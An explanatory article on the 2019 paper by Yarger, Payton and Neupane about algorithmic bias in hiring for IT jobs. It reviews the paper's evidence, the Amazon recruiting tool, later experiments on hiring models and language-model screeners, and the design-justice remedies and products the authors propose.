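# Fay Cobb Payton on algorithmic bias in hiring for IT jobs

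## The paper, its authors and its reception

Employers use talent acquisition software, or hiring software, to advertise jobs and to find, screen, test, rank or interview applicants. Lynette Yarger, Fay Cobb Payton and Bikalpa Neupane, in *Algorithmic Equity in the Hiring of Underrepresented IT Job Candidates* (2019), argue that this software can reproduce the exclusion of women, African American and Latinx people from jobs in information technology (IT). They describe a cycle in which a model trained on an employer's past decisions picks up the preferences in those decisions, and applicants from these groups lose out. Fewer of them then enter IT, the field that produces the next generation of hiring software, so the people most likely to notice the fault are absent when engineers design it. The authors propose that software makers design for equity from the start and that auditors check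 the results for decisions that are morally or legally unacceptable.

This conceptual paper draws on research in discrimination, personnel selection and computer science. The authors describe four commercial products that aim to reduce bias, and organise the discussion with design justice, a feminist framework for examining who designs a system and who benefits from it. They ran no experiments, tested no products and interviewed no applicants. Their factual claims are therefore only as strong as the works they cite, which range from a meta-analysis of field experiments to articles in *Forbes* and *Fast Company*. They acknowledge that nobody had yet measured whether the four products help or hinder efforts to diversify the technology field.

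### The authors and the grant

Payton worked as an engineer, developer and consultant before she took a doctorate in information and decision systems at Case Western Reserve University, according to Rutgers University – Newark's *Fay Cobb Payton, Ph.D*. She was a professor at North Carolina State University when the paper appeared, and the university's *Fay Cobb Payton* lists health care IT, health disparities and science education among her fields. As a program director at the US National Science Foundation, she started a programme to expand computing research at minority-serving institutions and worked on an initiative on fairness and accountability in AI. She is now a professor at Rutgers–Newark, where she directs the Institute for Data, Research and Innovation Science.

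Yarger, who earlier published as Lynette Kvasny, is a professor of information sciences and technology at Pennsylvania State University. On her faculty page, she calls herself a critical scholar, meaning that she thinks research should help change the conditions it describes. One of her earlier projects studied Black men's paths into IT careers. Neupane was her colleague at Penn State.

The project began more hopefully. In *Can Algorithms Reduce Bias in the IT Hiring Process?*, a conference abstract whose newest sources date from January 2018, Kvasny and Payton asked what happens when designers set out to build algorithms that detect and reduce unconscious bias. They started from the failings of implicit bias training, which teaches staff to notice their own unconscious prejudices. They reported that such training may not make a workforce more diverse, and that at Google it had fed a bitter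 public quarrel after the engineer James Damore circulated a memo against it. Software looked like a way to make hiring less biased without the quarrel. The 2019 paper keeps some of that hope in its account of the four products, but it also cites, as a warning, press reports from October 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool because it put women at a disadvantage.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the 2019 paper. In November 2018, HR Policy Association's *National Science Foundation, Penn State Launch Study of Bias in AI Recruiting* reported a federal grant of $225,000 to a Penn State team led by Yarger. NSF records list the paper under award 1841368, along with a 2024 follow-up study of how students judge AI hiring systems. Penn State lists an NSF exploratory project with Yarger as principal investigator, "Perceptions of Fairness and Justice in AI Software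 for Talent Acquisition", which ran from January 2019 to June 2021. These are very probably the same grant, since the leader, subject and dates all fit, although none of the three records gives both the sum and the award number.

The journal's manuscript number contains "10-2018", which suggests that the authors submitted a first version in October 2018, the month of the Amazon news. Emerald, which publishes *Online Information Review*, dates the online version to 31 December 2019, two weeks later than the date in NC State's press release. The paper appeared in print on 9 June 2020, in a special section on social and cultural biases in information, algorithms and systems.

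### How far IT falls short

Yarger and colleagues take their national figures from a 2018 summary by the software company Atlassian. Women held 24% of technical jobs in the United States, and African Americans and Latinos made up 5% of the workforce, though the wording leaves it unclear whether that is the share of each group or of both together. Big companies had promised to improve, with limited results. At Facebook, the share of women in IT roles rose from 16% to 17%, while the shares of African American and Latinx workers stayed at 1% and 3%. At Apple, women held 23% of IT roles. Yarger and colleagues put African American and Latinx employees at 9% and 13% of Apple's IT staff, far above the national figure, and do not discuss the difference.

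Government statistics provide a more reliable basis. *To Impress an Algorithm*, the 2024 follow-up by Girona and Yarger, quotes US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2020. The last column of the table shows the second figure divided by the first, so 1.0 would mean parity.

| Group | Share of all US workers | Share of computing and mathematics workers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 47% | 25% | 0.53 |
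| Black workers | 12% | 9% | 0.75 |
| Latinx or Hispanic workers | 18% | 8% | 0.44 |

By these numbers, Latinx workers are furthest from parity and Black workers are nearest to it. The 2019 paper's figures do not show this ranking. The two sets of figures count different jobs, so they cannot show a trend. The figures for broad groups also don't show differences within those groups. A 2016 *Science Daily* item on Yarger's earlier research, which appears in Penn State's *Media*, reported that Black men made up 2.2% of people in IT occupations.

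Fairer hiring software can close only the part of the gap that hiring decisions cause, so the causes of the gap matter here. Yarger and colleagues offer evidence on two. On hiring, they cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues of 28 field experiments, in which researchers sent employers matched applications from fictitious candidates who differed in race or ethnicity and counted the replies. White candidates received 36% more callbacks than African Americans and 24% more than Latinx candidates, and the difference for African Americans had not shrunk since 1989. This is strong evidence that human recruiters discriminate, though it covers the American labour market as a whole and not IT in particular.

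The other cause is turnover. For the 2017 Tech Leavers study, Scott, Klein and Onovakpuri surveyed 2,006 American adults who had left a technology job within the previous three years. They concluded that unfair treatment drives women and people of colour out of the industry, and that replacing employees who leave costs the industry more than $16 billion a year. If a company loses Black engineers as fast as it recruits them, a fair screening tool will not change its workforce for long.

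### What the authors mean by equity

Equity is the paper's central value, and Yarger and colleagues define it in more than one way. They first describe it as "the freedom from bias" in hiring software, which is a standard for a procedure. They then define it much more broadly, as giving all skilled specialists access to technology careers in inclusive workplaces where they can succeed. A company with an unbiased screening tool would still fail to meet the second definition if its teams drove people away, as the Tech Leavers study suggests many do.

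In their book *Data Feminism*, Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein take equity to mean tracing problems such as biased software back to the historical and political systems that produced unjust outcomes. Yarger and colleagues add that racial and ethnic minorities in the United States complete fewer years of schooling and receive fewer job opportunities, and that an algorithm that does not account for this may increase their disadvantage.

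Payton put the aim more simply in *Design Approach May Help Fix Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, NC State's press release on the paper, where she said that candidates should take part in hiring "on an equal footing". The phrase could mean that everyone follows the same rules or that everyone starts from the same position. The first reading fits better with her complaint in the same passage that hiring algorithms use markers of identity to shut out qualified people.

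The choice between equal treatment and correcting past disadvantage can affect who gets hired. In an invented example, an employer has one junior programming job and two applicants. Claire scores 82 on the coding test, after three years of programming lessons at school and a summer internship. Dana scores 78. Her school taught no programming, and she worked evenings to pay for university. Under equal treatment, the employer ranks both by their test scores and hires Claire. Under a policy of correcting past disadvantage, the employer takes into account how far Dana has come with less help, and may hire her instead.

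If people with Dana's history usually do better at work than their test scores suggest, the test understates her ability, and an employer who cares only about accuracy should adjust for that. Removing bias and correcting past disadvantage would then require the same adjustment. But if the score predicts both women's work equally well, Claire would be slightly better at the job, and the only reason to hire Dana would be equity in its historical sense. Yarger and colleagues do not say how an employer should decide.

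The ambiguity also affects their remedies. Blind hiring, in which the employer hides names, photos and similar details from those who judge applicants, treats everyone alike, but it can also remove the information needed for a correction. Another technique they describe makes a correction by giving extra weight to underrepresented groups in the training data, the past examples from which a model learns. A designer who wants to follow the paper has to decide which kind of equity to aim for before choosing between the two.

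### The moral case and the business case

Yarger and colleagues call diversity both a moral and a business imperative. Part of the moral case is that skilled applicants should not lose a career because of their race or gender. That argument needs no further evidence about who writes the software. The rest of the moral case concerns everyone AI systems affect in hiring, education, lending and criminal justice. The people who build these systems have power over how they work, and the authors think it wrong for one demographic group to hold that power alone. They add that engineers tend to overlook problems that neither they nor the people around them experience.

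That last step, that diverse teams build fairer software than homogeneous ones, is an empirical claim, and the circle described at the start of the paper depends on it. The authors support it with quotations from journalists and AI researchers and with pointed questions, but they cite no comparison of software built by different kinds of team. Five years later, Girona and Yarger write more cautiously that the industry's lack of diversity "may be inextricably linked" to biases in its systems.

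In the press release Payton made a business case for diversity. She spoke of "ample evidence" that a diverse and inclusive workforce raises a company's profits, and asked why anyone would turn down the chance to do right and earn more by it. The paper's main evidence for this is *Why Diversity Matters*, a 2015 study of 366 public companies by the consultancy McKinsey. Companies in the top group for ethnic and racial diversity were 35% more likely than others to have financial returns above the norm for their industry, and those in the top group for gender diversity were 15% more likely. The authors also quote an estimate by Todd Thibodeaux, then head of the trade association CompTIA, that diversity efforts could bring the IT industry an extra $400 billion in revenue a year.

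The 35% refers to a company's chance of beating the industry norm, not the size of its profit. If 40 in 100 of the less diverse companies beat the norm, 54 in 100 of the most diverse would do so. McKinsey also measured diversity among senior leaders, whereas Yarger and colleagues are concerned with programmers and data specialists. The correlation doesn't show whether diversity or profit came first, since profitable companies may find it easier to recruit widely.

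Jeremiah Green and John Hand (2024), in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, tried to reproduce the pattern McKinsey reported in this study and its successors. They compared the racial and ethnic diversity of executives at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, in mid-2020 with the companies' financial results from 2015 to 2019. They found no statistically significant relation between diversity and operating margin, sales growth, return on assets or shareholder return. They also criticised McKinsey for comparing diversity with profits from earlier years, which cannot show that diversity raises profits. Their result does not show that diversity costs money, and like McKinsey's it concerns executives. But it removes much of the support for the paper's claim of "ample evidence", and the paper offers no other evidence to replace it.

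Yarger and colleagues also make a more modest commercial argument, which holds up better. Applicants who think a selection process is unfair may complain publicly or sue, and discrimination costs companies money and damages their reputations. The HR Policy Association reported at the time that recruitment heads at its member companies routinely worried about whether hiring software would withstand scrutiny by federal regulators, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Legal risk gives a company a reason to check its software whether or not diversity raises its profits. But it is a weaker reason to do more than the law requires, and equity in its wider senses requires a good deal more.

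### Press coverage and citations

When NSF made the grant in 2018, before the paper appeared, the HR Policy Association told its members that the study mattered because Congress often draws on NSF-funded research when it writes laws. The association doubted that government agencies would want to examine algorithms directly and expected them to judge employers by outcomes. It also offered to help Penn State.

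NC State issued its press release in February 2020. Payton sounded more confident there than in the paper. She spoke of "guidelines" that could lead to workable solutions, whereas the paper lists open questions for designers and briefly applies them to existing products. Yarger and colleagues also stress who designs software, and want more women, Black and Latinx people among the designers. In the release, Payton instead asked developers of all backgrounds to consider and value people unlike themselves, which a company could attempt without hiring anyone new. Yarger kept to the paper's emphasis and spoke of the insights that underrepresented engineers bring from their own lives. Payton continued to speak publicly on the subject, and NC State's profile of her lists a July 2020 news item on bias in AI recruiting tools.

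Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 95 citations of the paper by June 2026. That is a respectable number for a short conceptual article, though it includes passing mentions as well as serious uses of the framework. Yarger's later work used some parts of the paper more than others. The title of a 2023 book chapter she wrote with Smith and Nedd includes part of the paper's circular argument, that building fair hiring systems requires the inclusion of "minoritized technology workers". Girona and Yarger repeated the concern about who designs the systems, but when they studied real job seekers, they took their framework from the organisational psychologist Stephen Gilliland's rules for what makes a selection procedure seem fair to applicants, rather than from design justice, the 2019 paper's main tool.

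## How hiring software can reproduce exclusion

Human recruiters are the baseline for judging hiring software because employers train models on recruiters' past decisions. Yarger and colleagues take their baseline from a meta-analysis by Quillian and colleagues, which reports callback gaps as ratios. The 36% gap means that employers who call back 10 of every 100 African American applicants call back 13 or 14 of every 100 comparable White applicants. Quillian and colleagues found the same lack of progress since 1989 after controlling for education, gender, occupation and local labour markets.

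A later experiment found the same problem at large companies. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Within the same employer, applicants with distinctively White names received callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. A model that copied such decisions exactly would be no more biased on average than the recruiters, but it would apply the same preference to every applicant. With human recruiters, an applicant rejected by one may do better with another.

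### Five sources of bias

Yarger and colleagues borrow a list of five sources of bias from Chou, Murillo and Ibars, who wrote it at Microsoft in 2017. Most of the examples they repeat with the list are about products other than hiring software, such as voice recognition, translation tools and photo filters. In the table, only the last example comes from the paper. The others are hypothetical and show how each kind of bias could arise in hiring.

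| Source | Meaning | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset bias | The training data do not represent the range of people the system will judge | Interview software trained mostly on native speakers makes errors when it transcribes other applicants |
| Association bias | The training data contain a cultural stereotype, which the model repeats or strengthens | A model associates engineering with men and ranks them higher for engineering jobs |
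| Automation bias | An automated decision overrides social or cultural considerations | A filter rejects everyone with a two-year career gap, including parents who stayed home with children |
| Interaction bias | People pass on their own biases by using the system | Recruiters open men's profiles more often, and a ranking tool that learns from clicks moves men up |
| Confirmation bias | Oversimplified personalisation relies on assumptions about a person or group | A website shows advertisements for executive jobs only to men |

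"Automation bias" more often means people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which also happens in hiring. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes two University of Washington studies, which found that AI screening showed racial and gender bias and that human reviewers mostly failed to catch it. Employers often defend the software by pointing to human review, and these findings weaken that defence.

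The paper's discussion soon departs from the five definitions. Under dataset bias, Yarger and colleagues mainly object to employers using social media posts to build psychological profiles of applicants, even though the posts may have nothing to do with the job. Under automation and interaction bias, they discuss opacity, because it is hard to tell whether an employer broke the law when nobody can explain why a model rejected someone. These concerns are reasonable, but they don't explain how a model comes to favour one group.

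The authors explain this under confirmation and association bias, where they discuss models trained on unfair past hiring decisions. This problem is distinct from dataset bias because an employer's records could cover as many women as men and still contain unfair decisions. Adding more records of the same kind would not help.

### Proxies and the 100-applicant example

Most hiring models use supervised learning, in which a program finds patterns that connect past applicants' details with an outcome, such as being hired, and uses those patterns to score new applicants. Deleting race or gender from the records does not always prevent discrimination, because other details can act as proxies that reveal or stand in for the deleted trait. Yarger and colleagues mention addresses, which can indicate race or income, and the names of colleges.

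Suppose an employer has records of 100 applicants, 90 men and 10 women. Its recruiters hired 45 of the men and 2 of the women. Five of the women listed a women's club on their résumés, and the recruiters hired one of them. The employer deletes gender from the records and trains a model on them to predict who gets hired. The hiring rate in the records is 20% for applicants who listed the club (1 of 5) and 48% for those who didn't (46 of 95), so the model gives lower scores to future applicants who list it.

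Membership made no difference to the recruiters, who also hired one of the five women without the club. If the employer had kept gender in the data, the model could have attributed the whole difference to gender and ignored the club. With gender deleted, the model penalizes the women who list the club and gives the other women the same higher score as the men. Five people are too few for a reliable pattern, but a model trained on thousands of résumés can combine many weak clues like this.

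A shortage of women in the data would not produce this penalty on its own. If the recruiters had hired half of the women who listed the club and half of those who didn't, there would have been no basis in the data for penalizing the club, however few women had applied.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case closely resembles this example. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters on software that an Amazon team in Edinburgh had been building since 2014. His sources were five anonymous people familiar with the project. The team created 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars.

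By 2015 Amazon had realised that its tool's ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but could not rule out that the models would use other proxies for gender. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

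Yarger and colleagues state that Amazon scrapped the tool in October 2018, but that is when Reuters published the story. They also write that the algorithm was systematically excluding women, which goes further than Dastin's account. His sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its output. Nobody has shown that a particular woman lost a job because of it.

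The case also does not clearly illustrate biased past decisions, because Dastin does not specify whether the models predicted whom Amazon had hired or simply rewarded similarity to earlier résumés. If they predicted hiring, the bias may have come from recruiters' decisions, as in the 100-applicant example. The large number of men among past applicants would have been enough to cause it if the models rewarded similarity. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random, so it is a poor guide to how a working product would behave.

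### What happened when economists tested the mechanism

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) provide much better evidence in *Hiring as Exploration*. They obtained 88,666 applications submitted to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Human recruiters had rejected about 95% of the applicants based on their résumés. The economists trained two models on the 2016–17 applications and calculated which applicants each would have picked to interview in 2018–19.

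The first was an ordinary supervised-learning model, which chose the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed. The second was a contextual bandit, a type of model named after the gambler's problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the machine with the best record against trying others that may be better. In hiring, the bandit model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

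*score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty*

The bonus is larger for applicants whose details are unusual in the training data. In a simplified example, one applicant has a predicted chance of 12% with an uncertainty of 1 point, and another has 10% with an uncertainty of 4 points. Supervised learning ranks the first applicant higher, but the bandit model scores them at about 14 and 18, which puts the second ahead.

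| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Contextual bandit | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

Supervised learning hurt Black and Hispanic applicants even more than Yarger and colleagues feared, cutting their share of interviews to less than half of what biased or inaccurate humans had given them. It raised women's share. The company's hiring record probably explains the difference. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires, whereas women made up 33% of applicants and 34% of hires. A model trained on that record was far more likely to mark down Black and Hispanic applicants than women. Training on past decisions is therefore dangerous for groups that fared badly in them, and those groups can vary from one employer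 to another.

The bandit result shows that accurate hiring software need not exclude people. The applicants the bandit algorithm chose for interviews were slightly less likely to be hired than those chosen by supervised learning, but far more likely than those chosen by the recruiters.

Li and colleagues ran this comparison on old records, without using either model in actual hiring. They knew the outcome only for applicants the company had interviewed, and estimated it for the rest from similar applicants. They checked these estimates in several ways, including by using the random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient recruiters, and the results agreed. A harder problem is that they measured "quality" by whether the company's own managers hired the applicant, and those managers may be biased. The bonus also shrinks as the model gathers data, so the gain in diversity would last only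 if the newly chosen applicants did well.

### Language models as recruiters

Yarger and colleagues wrote before employers began to screen résumés with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The paper's account doesn't fit these models exactly. Developers train them on enormous collections of text and then adjust their behaviour in further training, so a model can assess applicants without data on an employer's past decisions.

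Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 such models with the method economists use on human recruiters. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They had each model output "yes" or "no" on whether each applicant should get a phone interview. The researchers compared 24,024 pairs per model and ran a similar test for gender on 13 of the models.

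The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, a larger gap than the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues found among human recruiters. It gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the rest, it chose only the White applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times. It also favoured men by 1.92 points.

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. On gender, ten of the twelve later models favoured women and two showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first overcorrected the bias and later moved closer to neutrality. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their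 sample includes only one model from the older generation.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports contrary evidence from six models that anyone can download. The researchers varied the wording of the job advertisement. Assertive, competitive language lowered the scores of female candidates, and language that emphasised cooperation partly reversed the effect. Coded exclusionary language had a much larger effect, lowering the scores of non-White candidates. The effect sizes were 0.31 for gender and between 0.65 and 0.76 for race, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation of the groups.

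Gao and colleagues indicated applicants' gender and race only through names, while the second test gave the models explicit labels, which were the main cause of the differences it found. Real résumés rarely carry such labels, so the second test probably overstates the effect in ordinary use. Because Gao and colleagues changed only names, their test could not detect a penalty for a women's club, a historically Black college or a career gap. Most models gave small advantages to Black and female applicants when all else was equal, so AI screening does not always favour White men, but a model may still disadvantage these groups through other details.

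Unlike the two experiments, a study of algorithms from the assessment company Pymetrics examined a commercial hiring product in use. It found "clear racial disparities", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

### The claim that software rejects 72% of résumés

These problems matter more the more applicants software rejects. In *Hiring Algorithms Are Not Neutral*, Mann and O'Neil (2016) wrote that software "can in some cases" be efficient enough to remove 72% of résumés. Yarger and colleagues cite them but leave out that qualification, writing that in 2016, with algorithms screening résumés and running personality tests, nearly 72% of résumés "were weeded out before a human ever saw them".

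O'Neil also used the number in a *Guardian* article that year. getAbstract's summary of the article, *How Algorithms Rule Our Working Lives*, quotes her as writing that some 72% of CVs "are never seen by human eyes". *12 Ways to Optimize Your Resume for Applicant Tracking Systems* (Abdel-Halim, 2012) uses almost the same words and gives no source. Abdel-Halim co-founded Resunate, a company that sold a tool for getting résumés past such systems, so she had a commercial interest in a high figure. O'Neil may have found the number elsewhere, but it was circulating by 2012, so it cannot have originated as a measurement of hiring software in 2016.

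Better evidence is mixed. Enhancv, a company that sells help with résumés, interviewed 25 American recruiters and human resources staff, and 23 of them said that their systems do not automatically reject résumés for their formatting or content, according to BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants*. Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture ran a larger survey of 8,000 applicants and 2,250 hiring managers in the United States, Germany and Britain. It concluded that filters with excessive lists of requirements bar tens of millions of people from consideration, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

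The disagreement may partly concern what counts as rejection. If software ranks 200 applicants and a recruiter reads only the first 30, the software has rejected nobody, but the other 170 have lost their chance. A high rejection rate is not itself evidence of bias, because equity depends on which applicants are rejected. The recruiters in Li and colleagues' data rejected 95% of applicants without using an algorithm.

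### Does a uniform workforce keep the software biased?

According to the paper, hiring bias perpetuates itself because biased screening keeps IT teams homogeneous, and homogeneous teams overlook bias in the software they build.

Some evidence supports the first step. If the company that Li and colleagues studied had relied on supervised learning, it would have interviewed far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants for technical jobs, though more women. But screening is only one influence on who works in IT. Unfair treatment also drives people out. And many employers buy their hiring software from specialist firms, so an employer's biased screening only indirectly affects who makes that software.

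Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested part of the second step a year after the paper appeared. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to write a program that predicts people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a machine learning course at a university, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers divided them at random into four groups:

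- The first group received biased training data, from which some kinds of people were missing in a realistic way.
- The second received data without this fault.
- The third received the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the biased data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the fault.

Each program then made predictions for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. They also changed only a person's gender to see whether the prediction changed.

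Biased data caused most of the bias. The researchers found no evidence that programs written by women, minorities or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias were less biased. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic. The guide reduced bias when engineers understood and followed it, but most did not.

This is a serious difficulty for the paper's argument, at least about gender, since 29% of the engineers were women. The difficulty is much weaker for race, because only about 5% of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latinx, too few to show whether they would have done better. The engineers also worked alone on a task that someone else had defined. Yarger and colleagues think that diverse teams ask different questions about what to build and whom it might harm, and the engineers had no chance to ask such questions.

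Cowgill and colleagues did find a different advantage in diversity. Men's programs tended to make the same errors as other men's, so averaging two men's predictions left many of those errors in place. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled out more of them. This suggests that a mixed team can build more accurate software even if none of its members is better at noticing bias.

It also does not always follow that the software stays biased. Amazon found the fault in its tool within about a year, in an industry where men held most technical jobs. Between 2023 and 2024, the language models that Gao and colleagues tested went from favouring White men to favouring Black and female applicants, far too quickly for changes in the IT workforce to be the main reason.

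Bias can also sustain itself in a way that does not depend on who writes the code. An employer learns how well people perform only if it interviews or hires them. When a model rejects most applicants from a group, the employer collects little new information about that group, and the next version of the model keeps the same low estimates. Li and colleagues updated their supervised-learning model after every 100 applicants, and it still chose few Black and Hispanic people. The bandit model chose more because it favored applicants about whom there was little data. A more diverse team would face the same problem until it changed the data or how the model selects people.

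## Designing hiring software for equity

The paper's first remedy is to build equity into hiring software before any employer uses it. The abstract calls this approach feminist design thinking, but the body of the paper uses design justice, a framework that Sasha Costanza-Chock set out in *Design Justice* (2018). Design justice concerns how the design of objects and systems distributes risks, harms and benefits among groups of people. Its principles go back to a 2015 Detroit workshop of 30 designers, artists, technologists and community organisers. One principle is that a design's effect on a community matters more than the designer's intentions.

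Costanza-Chock takes from Black feminist thought the idea that race, class and gender work together, so that Black women can face discrimination that neither White women nor Black men face. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described a case in which Black women at General Motors lost a claim of such discrimination. The court saw no bias against women because the company hired White women, and it found too little evidence of bias against Black people in general.

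A developer who compares women with men, and then Black applicants with White ones, can miss bias against a subgroup such as Black men. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading AI models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men even when qualifications were identical. If a model favours Black women and penalizes Black men, a comparison of all Black applicants with all White applicants may show no difference.

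### Seven questions for a résumé screener

Yarger and colleagues adopt Costanza-Chock's seven prompts almost word for word but do not work through an example. The last column of the table gives hypothetical answers for a developer building software to rank applicants for junior programming jobs.

| Prompt | Question | What the developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Who gets to do design? | Pay recent job seekers, including some whom employers rejected, to join the design team |
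| Beneficiaries | Who do we design for, or with? | Treat applicants as users of the screener, not only the employer who buys it |
| Values | What values do we build in? | Score evidence of programming skill instead of resemblance to past employees |
| Scope | How do we frame the problem? | Ask whether the employer should rank résumés at all, or give everyone a short coding task |
| Sites | Where do we design, and who can take part there? | Hold design sessions at community colleges as well as at the company's office |
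| Ownership, accountability and political economy | Who owns and profits from the result, and how can a community gain control? | Give an applicants' organisation a vote on changes to the scoring |
| Discourse | What stories do we tell about how things are designed? | Publish what the screener measures and where it fails, and not advertise it as free of bias |

A conventional developer would probably start with the employer's old résumés and look for the model that best predicts who gets hired. A developer who first asks the question about scope might find that the employer requires a computer science degree for work that doesn't need one, a problem that no improvement to the ranking would solve.

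The prompts do not settle disagreements, however. A coding task may help self-taught programmers, but a parent with a full-time job may have no free evening for it. Costanza-Chock accepts that there are conflicts within and between marginalised groups, and writes that the field still needs ways to judge how closely a project follows the principles. Until it has them, a company's claim to practise design justice will be hard to disprove.

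Payton described a simpler practice in NC State's press release. Developers would set up a process for creating algorithms in which they consider an audience that includes women, Black people and Latinx people. This practice covers the prompts on beneficiaries and values, but not ownership or control.

According to Costanza-Chock, even diverse teams tend to imagine users from the dominant social group unless they specify their users in advance. If that is right, hiring more women and Black and Latinx engineers will not be enough to produce fairer software, which fits the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues. Payton's practice of naming the audience explicitly addresses this problem.

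But Costanza-Chock wants the people most affected by a design to lead and own it, whereas developers who consider an audience still make every decision themselves. Payton's appeal to profit also fits poorly with the framework. *Design Practices*, a chapter of Costanza-Chock's later book on design justice, criticises the habit of praising diverse teams for their profitability and reducing the whole problem to who gets hired.

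### Four products

Yarger and colleagues offer four commercial products as examples of design justice. Each changes a different part of the hiring process.

Textio's software helps employers write job advertisements. The company told customers that it analysed the hiring results of more than 10 million job posts a month. The software uses these results to predict how well a new advertisement will perform. A score of 75 means that it should do better than 75% of comparable posts. A separate meter estimates whether the wording will attract more men or more women. For example, Textio's analyst found that "rock star" drew more male job seekers, and the software suggests "high performer" instead. The wording may matter more now that employers use language models, since competitive language lowered female candidates' scores in the experiment on open-weight models. In 2024, Girona and Yarger still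 listed Textio among the platforms that employers were adopting.

Blendoor collected candidates' profiles from job boards and employers' systems and removed names, photographs and dates before recruiters saw them. According to Wellfound, a directory of start-ups, Blendoor revealed a candidate's identity once the employer approved the profile, then tracked candidates' demographics at each later stage. Wellfound lists one funding round for the company, of $100,000.

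GapJumpers replaces the first reading of résumés with a test. An employer sets a task that resembles the job, applicants complete it anonymously, and the software grades the answers and ranks the applicants. Managers use the ranking to choose whom to interview, without seeing names.

Interviewing.io let university students practise technical interviews anonymously and for free. The company recorded the conversation, data about the student's code and feedback from both sides. The best performers could interview with employers on the platform. It offered a way into technology companies for students who did not attend an elite university or have useful contacts.

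These are sensible ideas, but most of them address a different problem from the one in the paper's title. Blendoor, GapJumpers and interviewing.io address human bias, mainly by limiting what recruiters can see. They do not show how to build a fair model for ranking résumés, the kind of software that failed at Amazon.

The evidence is also limited, as the authors admit, and they rely on the companies for much of their description. Interviewing.io reported that 38% of its university candidates came from underrepresented backgrounds and 82% from non-elite universities. Those figures show who used the service. If few of these students received job offers, the service would have widened access to practice interviews without changing who works in IT.

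The products do well on some of the seven prompts and badly on others. Blendoor does well on the first because its founder, Stephanie Lampkin, is a Black woman engineer, although the paper's discussion of Blendoor does not mention her. The paper does not describe applicants governing or owning any of the four products. On the ownership prompt, Yarger and colleagues discuss why fair hiring matters to employers. Costanza-Chock instead has in mind projects such as Contratados, a website where migrant workers review employers and recruitment agents, or job platforms that workers own together.

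HASTAC's *Design Justice* (2022), a review of part of Costanza-Chock's book, explains that design justice differs from approaches that only remove or balance out bias. By that standard, three of the products are closer to those approaches than to design justice. An employer could still reasonably use the prompts as a checklist without accepting community ownership, but that is a smaller commitment than the framework calls for.

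### What blind hiring can and cannot do

Blind hiring hides applicants' names so that recruiters cannot react to them. Yarger and colleagues cite research by Kang and colleagues on "résumé whitening", in which African American job seekers already conceal or play down racial cues because they expect discrimination. If software hid these cues for everyone, applicants would not have to decide whether to do it themselves.

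Blendoor, as the paper describes it, leaves proxies for applicants' identities in place. For example, a recruiter may infer that an applicant is Black from a profile that mentions Howard University, a historically Black institution. According to its entry, Wellfound promises to hide any indicator of gender, race or age, but this would also hide much of the applicant's education and experience from the employer. Blind hiring also ends once the employer meets the applicant at an interview.

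Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, make the more basic objection that race and gender are systems of power that affect how people judge one another, so nobody can simply remove them from an applicant. They studied the marketing of three companies, HireVue, Retorio and myInterview, whose products assessed personality from recorded interviews. Retorio, for example, called its models "blind to age, gender, or skin color". Treating everyone as the same can make it easier to overlook what some applicants need for a fair assessment. Drage and Mackereth also fear that a company that buys software to improve its diversity will leave a hostile workplace unchanged.

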